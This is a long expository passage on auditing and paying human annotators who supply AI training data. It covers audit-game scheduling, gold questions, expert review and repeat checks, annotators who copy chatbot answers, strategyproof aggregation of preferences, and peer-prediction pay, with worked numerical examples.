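The hospital in the 2013 model has one auditor, who can check any target but only one at a time. A developer has many reviewers, and someone who can assess legal arguments may be unable to assess code. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several auditors, each restricted to certain targets and able to check at most one of them.

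The paper uses one coverage probability per target and a set of limits, rather than the more obvious choice of a separate probability for every pair of auditor and target. If only two reviewers can check legal work, for example, the coverages of all the legal targets can add up to at most 2. These limits guarantee that a schedule with those coverages exists. In the worst case there are exponentially many limits, but the number stays manageable if the targets fall into a few types or if each group of auditors has its own area. A developer with separate teams for law, medicine and code would probably meet the second condition, though the paper's examples are hospitals, tax offices and managers who check their own staff.

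The experiments compared running times with and without this simplification, using random payoffs and averaging over five runs.

| Game | Targets | Auditors | Minutes with simplification | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit game | 100 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Audit game | 200 | 100 | 81 | 234 |
| Security game | 3,000 | 500 | 28 | 8,500 |
| Security game | 5,000 | 1,000 | 119 | 110,000 |

Solving the audit games was up to three times faster. The reported gain of over 100 times for security games is less certain, because Blocki and colleagues stopped the slow runs after 12 hours and extrapolated the last two figures. The audit games take longer because the program solves the whole problem at 200 penalties. The ORIGAMI algorithm can handle a million targets, but the schedule it recommends may be impossible to carry out when auditors have restrictions. These results all concern calculation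 speed, and the experiments did not test whether the policies deter anyone.

The 2014 paper also lets the penalty differ between targets, and shows that the best penalty for the target the attacker ends up choosing is always zero. If the defender can't prevent every violation, it wants the attacker to choose a relatively harmless one, and penalising that one would push her towards something worse. A labelling firm would find this hard to defend to its clients, since it would have to announce that one kind of cheating goes unpunished.

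### Several ways to cheat

A provider can often cheat in several ways, each of which takes a different kind of check to detect. She might paste a chatbot's answer into a demonstration, click at random through comparisons or claim hours she didn't work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti ask how a firm should divide its budget among such "channels". In their lending model, the channels are claims that an applicant can fake, such as income and assets.

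Applicants differ in how much they gain by faking, so raising the audit rate for one form of cheating deters a few more of them at a time. Under the best allocation, the last dollar spent auditing each form of cheating prevents the same amount of harm. The allocation therefore depends on how many people a slightly higher audit rate would deter and how much harm they do, not on how much the most tempted person could gain.

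Suppose 100 annotators could each gain between $0 and $4 per batch by clicking at random, and another 100 could each gain between $0 and $8 by pasting in chatbot text. In both groups, the number of annotators falls linearly as the gain rises, reaching zero at the top of the range. Anyone caught loses $40, and each cheat does equal harm. If the two audit rates must add up to 10%, the rule assigns 6% to random clicking and 4% to pasting. This deters 84 of the potential clickers and 36 of the potential pasters, for a total of 120. Spending everything on pasting, where the gains are largest, would deter only 75. An equal split would deter about 119, so the rule adds very little in this case.

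The rule assumes that people don't switch channels. If they do, the firm has to recalculate after each small change in its audit rates. Overlapping channels can make the best policy extremely hard to find. Suppose there are five channels for cheating, A to E, and the firm has the budget to make any three unprofitable. Five annotators each know two channels: A and B, A and C, B and C, C and D, or D and E. The firm has to make both of an annotator's channels unprofitable to deter her, because otherwise she uses the other one. Targeting A, B and C therefore deters three annotators, while targeting C, D and E deters only two.

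With five channels, the developer can check every combination by hand. With 50 channels and a budget for 25, there are about 126 trillion combinations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof matches the problem to a well-known network problem, in which each point represents a way of cheating and each line between two points represents a cheater. The task is to choose a fixed number of points with as many lines as possible between them.

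The difficulty comes from the hard cap on inspections. If the firm can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price each, the problem becomes tractable again. Closing A makes closing B more valuable. Without a cap, the firm can do both whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, but under a cap, closing B may mean leaving D open. A developer with a fixed number of expert reviewers faces a cap in the short run, while one that can hire more may face something closer to the easier problem.

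The tractability result holds only if the firm values deterrence alone. A developer would also value catching people who cheat anyway, because it could then delete their data, and the proof fails in that case. The hardness result is probably not a serious obstacle for most labelling firms, because an exact method works when there are few channels, even if there are many kinds of cheater.

### What the airport and port systems measured

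Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe the main deployments, which they helped to build, in *Game Theory for Security* (2012). Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system called ARMOR since 2007 to place road checkpoints and send dog patrols around eight terminals. The Federal Air Marshals Service began using a similar system in 2009 to schedule marshals on international flights, and the Coast Guard began using one in 2011 for patrols in the port of Boston.

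Years of use show that the systems are practical, but they don't show whether the schedules reduce attacks. According to Tambe and colleagues, the Boston system was the first whose evaluation provided real-world data. The evaluators compared its schedules with ones people had made, and asked a team of mock attackers to assess it. Neither exercise measured real attacks, which are probably too rare for anyone to detect a change. Kim and colleagues credit security games with saving the US government over $100 million, but those savings don't show that the games prevented attacks.

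A trial on the Los Angeles Metro was closer to the developer's problem. Passengers could board without passing a barrier, and one estimate put the annual loss from unpaid fares at $5.6 million. The Sheriff's Department was testing game-theoretic patrols and measuring how much revenue they recovered, but the 2012 paper gives no results from the trial. A labelling firm could run a similar test by assigning annotators to either the new audit schedule or the old one, then having experts recheck a random sample of work from both groups. Careless work is common enough for such a test to detect a difference.

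### More than one attack

The assumption of a single attack is reasonable for a bomb at an airport but fits data auditing less well, because a provider can corrupt several kinds of data in the same week and poisoning usually takes many examples.

*Additive Security Games* (2022) covers games in which the attacker hits several targets and each side's payoffs add up across them. In the three-target example, the policy that worked best against a single attack, with coverages of 0.38, 0.22 and 0, leaves every kind of data profitable to corrupt. A provider that can attack several targets therefore corrupts all three, and the developer expects to lose about 44. The developer would do better to put slightly more than 0.5 on safety, which makes corrupting the safety comparisons unprofitable, and the rest on coding. The provider then corrupts only the coding demonstrations and chat, and the developer's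 expected loss falls to about 14.

Adding up her payoffs assumes that she receives a separate penalty each time she is caught. If the firm instead ends her contract the first time it catches her and takes away everything she gained, a second offence adds less to her risk. Under the original policy, her best plan would then be to corrupt both coding and the unaudited chat, for an average payoff of 4. *Additive Security Games* notes that games with non-additive payoffs have received much less attention.

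### Harms that depend on one another

The assumption of independent payoffs also suits airports, because guarding one terminal doesn't change the damage from a bomb in another, but payoffs in training data often depend on each other. If three annotators label the same comparison and the developer takes the majority answer, one false label does no harm unless another annotator also gets it wrong. And if an auditor finds a suspicious phrase in one batch, the developer can search every other batch for it, so a single audit may protect many targets.

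Poisoning may also work only above a threshold. Suppose an attack needs at least 250 poisoned documents to reach the training set. An audit that finds and deletes 10% of them doesn't reduce the harm by 10%, because the poisoner can supply 278 instead of 250. It would be better to remove everything from the same source, if the developer can tell which documents came from it.

### Payoffs that nobody knows

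To calculate the coverages, the developer needs to know the provider's payoffs as well as its own losses. A small error in the provider's payoffs can greatly increase the developer's loss, because the best policy leaves the provider almost indifferent between two targets. Suppose the developer assumes that she gains 10 from corrupting safety comparisons, but she actually gains 11. Under the policy calculated from 10, she expects about 3.1 from safety and 2.4 from coding, so she corrupts the safety comparisons and the developer's expected loss rises from 7.8 to 31.

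Tambe and colleagues list open problems for security games that include errors in the payoffs, attackers who reason imperfectly, and defenders who fail to carry out the plan. Methods existed for each kind of uncertainty, but none handled them all. The Boston system dealt with imperfect reasoning by assuming that attackers usually, but not always, choose the better target.

The developer in the example can protect itself by keeping a margin, which adds little to its expected loss. If it raises the coverage of safety to 0.42 and lowers that of coding to 0.18, its expected loss rises from 7.8 to 8.2. The provider then still prefers to corrupt the coding demonstrations as long as her true gain from corrupting the safety data is below about 12.6.

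## Catching careless work: test questions, expert review, consistency checks and bonus pay

In most of the audit examples so far, the auditor recognises 80% of bad work. With preference data the figure can be far lower, because a careless label often looks exactly like a careful one. Developers therefore have to judge an annotator by her results over many comparisons and decide how those results should affect her pay.

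### Why one disagreement says little

Liu and colleagues model an annotator who either pays attention to a comparison or flips a coin, and they write η (eta) for the share of comparisons she pays attention to. If 70% of careful people prefer answer A, she chooses A with 70% probability when she pays attention.

Suppose an annotator guesses on 20% of her comparisons, and a careful expert rechecks one where 70% of careful people prefer option A. If she paid attention, she and the expert agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she guessed, they agree 50% of the time. A disagreement raises the probability that she guessed on this comparison from 20% to only 23%. If 98% of careful people preferred A, the same disagreement would raise it to 76%.

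In general, the probability that a label passes a check is

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how informative the check is. At c = 0, careful and careless annotators pass equally often. At c = 1, a fully attentive annotator always passes. For expert review, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose A. With a 70% split it is only 0.16.

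### Gold questions

A gold question avoids most of this ambiguity because the developer already knows the answer. An annotator who attends to 80% of her tasks and guesses on the rest should get about 90% of the gold questions right, since half her guesses are correct. If fully attentive annotators never miss a gold question, 29 of these questions give a 95% chance of catching her in at least one mistake.

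Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say a good gold question must have a clear answer and look like the ordinary tasks, so that annotators treat it the same way. They find candidates with a reward model, choosing the comparisons where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest that experts then filter the list. They tested one such model on six preference datasets. On most of them, among the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the six, so the agreement there is weak evidence about human preferences.

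The same paper recommends a few dozen to a hundred gold questions. Workers who pool what they know can identify a smaller set.

Gold questions need clear answers, so they can't show how an annotator handles close calls. Under the model's assumptions, she attends to easy and hard comparisons alike. If she does the easy half of her work carefully and guesses on the hard half, she will get every gold question right, and the developer will conclude that she attended to everything.

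### Expert review

An expert can recheck any comparison, including the hard ones, but the developer then needs many more checks. Liu and colleagues consider a developer who wants to distinguish an annotator with η of at least η₁ from one with η of at most η₀, for example 100% and 80%. They prove that, for any test, the chance of passing the careless annotator plus the chance of failing the careful one is at least

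½ × exp(−nD),

where n is the number of labels checked and D measures how much the two annotators' labels differ statistically. If most comparisons are close calls, D is tiny and n has to be large. The bound holds even for an expert who knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer, which no real expert does.

Liu and colleagues calculated this bound for four preference datasets, using preference models to estimate the true shares where necessary. Three of the datasets needed 100 to 500 checks to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer was usually clearly better. An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, so a weekly assessment could mean rechecking a few hundred of them. A developer that can pay experts for that many checks could have them label the data instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

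### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose checking an annotator's labels against her own instead of an expert's. The developer slips repeats of some comparisons into her work and counts how often her two labels match. They match half the time if she guessed and with probability 1 − δ/2 if she paid attention, where δ (delta) measures how unstable careful judgments are. The informativeness c is then 1 − δ, whatever other people think of the two answers. In the earlier cost example, a repeat would cost $1, compared with $4.50 for a specialist's check.

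The table applies these formulas to an annotator who attends to every comparison and one who attends to 80% of them. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell them apart with at most a 5% chance of misclassifying either one.

| Check | Pass rate, full attention | Pass rate, 80% attention | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question that careful people never miss | 100% | 90% | 29 |
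| Expert review, 90% of careful people prefer the same answer | 82% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| Expert review, 70% prefer the same answer | 58% | 56.4% | About 10,000 |
| Repeat, careful people match themselves 99% of the time | 99% | 89.2% | About 60 |
| Repeat, careful people match themselves 68% of the time | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |

The 99% corresponds to δ = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their pay calculations. They argue that δ should be small because a committed annotator's preferences are stable.

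The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much" better (74%) than "slightly" better (59%). The 68% may understate how stable careful people are, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a mismatch, and some may have been careless on one of the two occasions. It is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten people.

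Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent. When they saw a pair of answers again, their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar the answers were, which is probably easier to judge consistently than which answer is better.

If the true figure is near 68%, a repeat is still more informative than an expert check on close calls. The expert check becomes more informative once more than about 80% of careful people prefer the same answer. A developer should therefore measure δ on its own tasks, for instance with a few trusted annotators, before relying on repeats.

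Repeating a random sample of an annotator's comparisons does catch someone who guesses only on the hard ones, because the sample includes some of those. If her careful labels match 99% of the time, her overall match rate is about 75%. But the method relies on careless people guessing afresh each time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match herself perfectly without reading either one. So will someone who always clicks on the left, unless the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time.

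### Turning the results into pay

Liu and colleagues then model how a developer should pay an annotator based on n checks. The developer announces a pay rule, the annotator decides how much attention to give, and the developer runs the checks and pays her. She weighs her pay against her effort, and each further increase in attention takes at least as much effort as the one before.

They compare the outcome with an ideal in which the developer sees η directly and pays the annotator just enough to make the best level of attention worthwhile for her. When pay depends on a limited number of checks, it also depends partly on luck. A risk-averse annotator prefers a guaranteed $20 to a gamble that averages $20, so the developer has to pay her more on average. The developer's loss relative to the ideal is roughly proportional to the variance of the annotator's pay.

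One option is linear pay, which is a base amount plus a sum proportional to the share of checks the worker passes. The variance of an average over n checks falls as 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that no other pay rule can make the shortfall fall at a faster rate, although another rule might reduce it by a constant factor.

The other option is a pass-or-fail bonus, which she gets if she answers at least a set share of the gold questions correctly. Suppose the pass mark is 85%, and she attends to 80% of tasks and so gets 90% of gold questions right. With 100 gold questions, she misses the bonus about 4% of the time. With 400, she misses it less than 0.1% of the time. If her effort were fixed, luck would barely affect her pay once there were many gold questions, because the chance of an unlucky failure falls exponentially as their number grows.

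But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can reduce her effort. With 400 questions, she could attend to only 76% of tasks and still miss the bonus just 3% of the time. She keeps cutting back until doing so any further would lose her more in bonuses than it saves her in effort. As n grows, she settles closer to the pass mark, and the gap shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). The developer can raise the pass mark until she attends to 80% of tasks again, but she will then be close to the new mark. Her chance of failing therefore falls much more slowly than it would with fixed effort, and the developer's shortfall shrinks only as 1/√(n log n).

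Ignoring constants, going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall by 75% with linear pay and by 56% with a pass-or-fail bonus, where the formula goes from 0.047 to 0.020. By comparison, an error that fell exponentially and was a tenth of its original size after 100 checks would be a ten-thousandth of it after 400.

Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the slower rate for pass-or-fail bonuses applies to a broad class of quality measures, including scores for written demonstrations.

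The informativeness of each check matters as well. In both formulas, n is multiplied by

I = c² / (1 − c²η²),

where η is the level of attention the developer wants. If that level is 80%, I is about 2.5 for repeats that careful people match 99% of the time, but only 0.14 if they match 68% of the time. Linear pay would then need about 18 times as many repeats to achieve the same shortfall.

In simulations with δ = 0.02 and invented costs of effort, repeats generally left the developer closer to the ideal than expert review did. The advantage was largest on a dataset where most comparisons are between responses of similar quality. Liu and colleagues report broadly the same pattern for other values of δ.

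The annotator's work slips towards the pass mark only if she can adjust her effort finely. She can't do that in the earlier deterrence examples, where she either does a batch properly or fakes it. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii that pass-or-fail bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast when only a few levels of effort are possible.

The results also depend on her disliking risk. If she cared only about her average pay, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single check, but the payments could be absurd. Suppose that attending to 90% of tasks instead of 80% would cost her $1 of effort, and that she would take the job only if she earned at least $20 on average. With one gold question, the developer could keep her at 80% by paying her $22 for a right answer and $2 for a wrong one. With one expert check on a comparison where careful people split 70 to 30, the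 developer would have to pay her about $75 if the expert agreed with her and charge her about $50 if not.

### Do gold questions make people work harder?

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with a notice telling them which answer to select.

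| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, passed both gold questions | Accuracy, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With a notice | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. Their gap was 4.1 points larger, which is less than a third of one question per person, and with 45 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Some conscientious people may also have failed the notices. One notice was an instruction to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, although the annotators' job was to choose the safer answer.

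All 90 annotators could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. It does suggest that people who pass gold questions tend to do better on other tasks, which helps a developer decide whose work to keep. To measure the bonus's effect on effort, the developer could offer it to a random half of its annotators, give everyone the same questions and compare the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary tasks.

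### Annotators who ask a chatbot

In the model, an annotator either works attentively or guesses, but she can also ask a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in short surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025. They logged what participants copied and pasted, and asked them whether they had used AI. In the basic version, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so past ratings were no safeguard. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and they would have missed anyone who retyped its answers.

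Some common warning signs worked badly. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting showed that they had. Flagged participants didn't finish faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. But only 67% of them answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answer that question easily, so these participants may have used one for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

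For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign, though Xu and Malkin's timings suggest this would miss many cases. The same number relied on an AI-like writing style, and only five used automated detectors, none of which is reliable everywhere.

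Fully automated respondents appear to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to take part, objected that outside researchers could not test the detector. The study looked for software that completes whole surveys, so its low figures don't contradict Xu and Malkin's.

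These studies cover surveys and written answers, so applying them to preference data is an inference. Detection is probably harder there, because an annotator who copies a chatbot's choice between A and B leaves no text to analyse and doesn't need to paste anything. She may also do well on the usual checks. For example, if a developer picks gold questions because a reward model predicts the answers with high confidence, a chatbot probably gets them right.

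Chatbots can be very consistent too. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 items twice, and the two sets of labels scored 0.99 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Swapping the order of the answers might expose some copying from chatbots. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas in both orders, and its verdicts on significance and clarity were consistent only 72% to 76% of the time. Ten people who repeated their own comparisons after three days were no more consistent.

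*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for information that a chatbot could not have supplied. The developer has a language model label the same items, then takes, for example, all the comments that the model labelled "toxic". Careful annotators will reject that label for some of these comments, and tend to reject it for the same ones. Annotators are scored on this shared pattern, so those who copied the chatbot or guessed will score close to zero.

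The method was the most robust of those tested when Zhang and colleagues added simulated cheats to real labels. It works best if the developer uses the same language model as the cheats. It is much weaker against someone who forms her own opinion and then selectively mixes it with the chatbot's answer, and catching her may require many items with known answers. This strategy would save her little effort, so she is more likely to be a manipulator than a tired worker.

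### Working only on what the developer checks

Blocking one shortcut can push people towards another. Xu and Malkin also ran their survey on Mechanical Turk with copying and pasting disabled. They estimate that at least 27.5% of the 51 participants may still have used a chatbot, and some seem to have altered the web page to get round the restriction. They also found that 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

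In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some parts of the work. A stronger incentive for the measured parts can draw effort away from the rest, so a flat wage may work better than a bonus.

Suppose an annotator is willing to spend six minutes on each comparison for a flat fee. The developer asks her to spend three minutes checking facts and three judging which answer would help the user more, and she doesn't mind how she divides the time. Experts can audit the facts but not the judgment. If the developer offers a bonus for catching factual errors, she may spend seven minutes checking facts and none on judgment. The developer then gains four minutes of fact-checking but loses three minutes of judgment, which may have been worth more.

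This argument applies only to annotators who would do some unmeasured work without a bonus. If an annotator would otherwise guess at everything, she has no unmeasured work to cut back, so paying her to check facts can only help. Annotators are probably a mix of both kinds, as the fundraisers in the call-centre study seem to have been.

A developer could instead pay a flat fee and use gold questions only to decide whom to rehire. But an annotator who wants more work would still have much the same reason to concentrate on whatever the gold questions test.

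## Feedback that expresses an opinion, where an audit has no right answer to check

An annotator may read every answer carefully and still exaggerate her opinion to pull the model further towards it. She passes the gold questions, and her answers to repeated comparisons agree as long as she exaggerates the same way each time.

Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions on a ten-point scale, and their true views are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5. The annotator whose view is 8 can report 10, which raises the mean to 5.4 and brings the model closer to what she wants. An auditor can't call the 10 an error, since someone else might sincerely hold that view.

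If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 5 whether she reports 8 or 10. She can move it only by reporting a number below 5, which moves it away from her own view. None of the other four can gain by lying either. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a single line and everyone prefers outcomes nearer to her own view, a result that goes back to Hervé Moulin's work on voting. The drawback is that the median ignores strength of feeling. If the fifth annotator sincerely believed in 10, the model would still be set at 5.

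### Misreporting in comparisons

Most preference data records only which answer won, so an annotator can't exaggerate a score, but she can lie about which answer she prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Borda count is a voting rule that voters can manipulate, so annotators have an incentive to misreport.

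Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%, so the model learns to prefer A. If the two annotators who favour B claim to like C more than A, A's average falls to 60% and the model learns to prefer B. They have lied only about A and C, and an auditor who looked at those labels might not connect them with B.

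Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the training data. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. Most customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students lose advice they need to afford college. A comparison of two answers doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person judging them. A poorer student who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate, and doing so might improve the chatbot.

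### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about how the finished model behaves. Each annotator values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants to maximise the average value across annotators. An annotator misreports by labelling her comparisons as if her weights were different.

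One of their examples has two features, which could be detail and caution. Annotator 1 cares only about detail and annotator 2 only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. With honest labels, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth only 0.5, less than B's 0.75, and the developer chooses B. The value she gets rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

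For one existing training method, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator among many can reduce the average value almost to zero when nearly the maximum was possible. The annotator does this by claiming to feel strongly about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. This is a worst case built for the proof, so it doesn't show how far one annotator could move a real chatbot.

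Complete protection can also greatly reduce the average benefit to annotators. With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The average can then be low because that voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or because nobody may like either option.

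A fairer variant picks the favoured voter at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof mechanism. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only if its author is picked, and it then sets the result. In the ten-point example the result would average 5, but the developer could get a model set at 2 or 8. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

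### Taking the median of annotators' values

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit the gain from strategic feedback without eliminating it. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's weights from her labels and puts a margin of error around the estimate. For every combination of weights within those margins, it takes the median across annotators for each feature. It then chooses the model behaviour whose worst score across the resulting sets of medians is highest.

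The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, so that the argument for the median on a single line applies to one feature at a time. It doesn't cover the example with answers A and B, where the developer can get more detail only by giving up caution. Many real choices between answers probably involve such trade-offs.

Ignoring logarithms, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to

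κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she labels, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The developer chooses the comparisons, so she can't influence κ.

The model's shortfall from the best achievable average has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one labels. Doubling the number of annotators cuts the first part by about 30%. To keep the second from growing, each annotator must label four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many labels in total.

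The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as more annotators join, which it won't if their views are skewed. If four in five students give Pell Grant information a weight of −1 and the rest give it +10, the mean is +1.2 and the median is −1, however many students take part. The method also assumes that values are linear in known features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of reward function to future work.

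A developer could test how easily annotators can manipulate its existing method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how researchers examine auctions designed by neural networks by searching for the false bid that would gain a bidder the most. Applying this to preference data is an inference, but a developer could alter one simulated annotator's labels, retrain a small reward model and measure how far the model moves towards her true preferences. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss profitable lies and make a mechanism look safer than it is.

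### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

If the developer later finds out which answer was right, it can give more weight to annotators with a good record. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this over T rounds. For each comparison, an annotator reports a probability between 0 and 1 that the first answer is better. The developer averages the reports using the current weights, trains the model, and learns from customers' experience which answer they preferred. It then multiplies each annotator's weight by

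1 − α × (her average squared error),

where α sets how quickly weights change.

An annotator who wants as much influence as possible does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the first answer is better, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With five annotators and 100 rounds, the paper's formula sets α at about 0.12. An annotator who exaggerated this way in every round would end with about a third of the weight of an honest annotator with the same beliefs.

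Hao and Duan measure regret, which is the total squared error of the combined feedback minus that of the best single annotator in hindsight. If annotators keep equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the average gap per round may never close. With reweighting, regret grows no faster than √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the upper bound on the average gap. Their simulations agree with these results but use randomly generated annotators and outcomes.

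They also find that annotators lie under a median rule when each wants the developer to select her report, because she then tries to guess where the median will be. This doesn't contradict the ten-point example, where the annotator wants the result to be close to her own view.

The reweighting method needs a correct outcome for every comparison, but on a contested question a customer's reaction is another opinion. Suppose 80% of customers prefer the first answer and an annotator sincerely prefers the second. Her expected squared error is 0.8 if she reports 0 to express her own preference, but 0.16 if she reports 0.8, so she keeps her influence by predicting what customers prefer. The model avoids this conflict by defining her preference as her belief about the outcome.

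The follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), uses prompts with a factual answer, such as whether a road is congested. A navigation company could check the reports against delayed data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road detectors. According to the paper, generic crowdsourcing tasks have no such verification.

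### Paying annotators for agreement

Peer prediction does without a known answer. It pays an annotator according to how her reports compare with other people's. The simplest version pays her whenever she matches a colleague, but then everyone can earn the maximum by always choosing the answer on the left. A better rule, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

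score = match rate on the same comparisons − match rate across different comparisons.

Suppose careful annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each kind of answer appears on the left in half of the comparisons. Suppose also that the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons.

| What she does | What her colleague does | Same comparisons | Different comparisons | Score |
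|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Reads carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Flips a coin | Reads carefully | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks left | Always picks left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reads carefully | Picks the longer answer | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |

The rule defeats coin-flipping and always choosing left. But if everyone picks the longer answer, they all earn more than they would if everyone read carefully, and anyone who switches to careful reading earns less. Picking the longer answer is therefore an equilibrium, even though the labels then show only which answer was longer.

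Gao and colleagues call such equilibria uninformative. They prove that for any rule of this kind that works without prior knowledge of how people's judgments are distributed, there are situations where everyone does better by reporting the signal that is easier to observe. This is because a payment rule that uses only the reports can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something easier to notice. In some of the experiments they cite, people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

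### Peer prediction combined with expert checks

One remedy is to have an expert check some comparisons and use peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare this hybrid with a simpler scheme that pays a flat amount for every unchecked comparison. Their motivating example was students grading one another's essays, so applying their analysis to preference data is an inference.

To continue the example, suppose each point of score pays $1, reading carefully costs an annotator 6 cents of effort per comparison, and the expert is as accurate as a careful annotator. On a checked comparison, careful reading earns 32 cents on average and picking the longer answer earns 8. With flat pay for the rest, careful reading is worthwhile if

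p × (32 − 8) ≥ 6,

where p is the share of comparisons the expert checks. That gives 25%, and it doesn't matter what the other annotators do.

Under the hybrid, with the expert still checking 25% of comparisons, annotators who all pick the longer answer earn 39.5 cents per comparison, while annotators who all read carefully earn 26 cents after subtracting the value of their effort. The expert has to check 57% of comparisons before careful reading leaves the group as well off as the shortcut does, and 73% before one annotator would gain by abandoning the shortcut while the others keep using it. Peer prediction raises the number of checks needed because it rewards the shortcut on every unchecked comparison.

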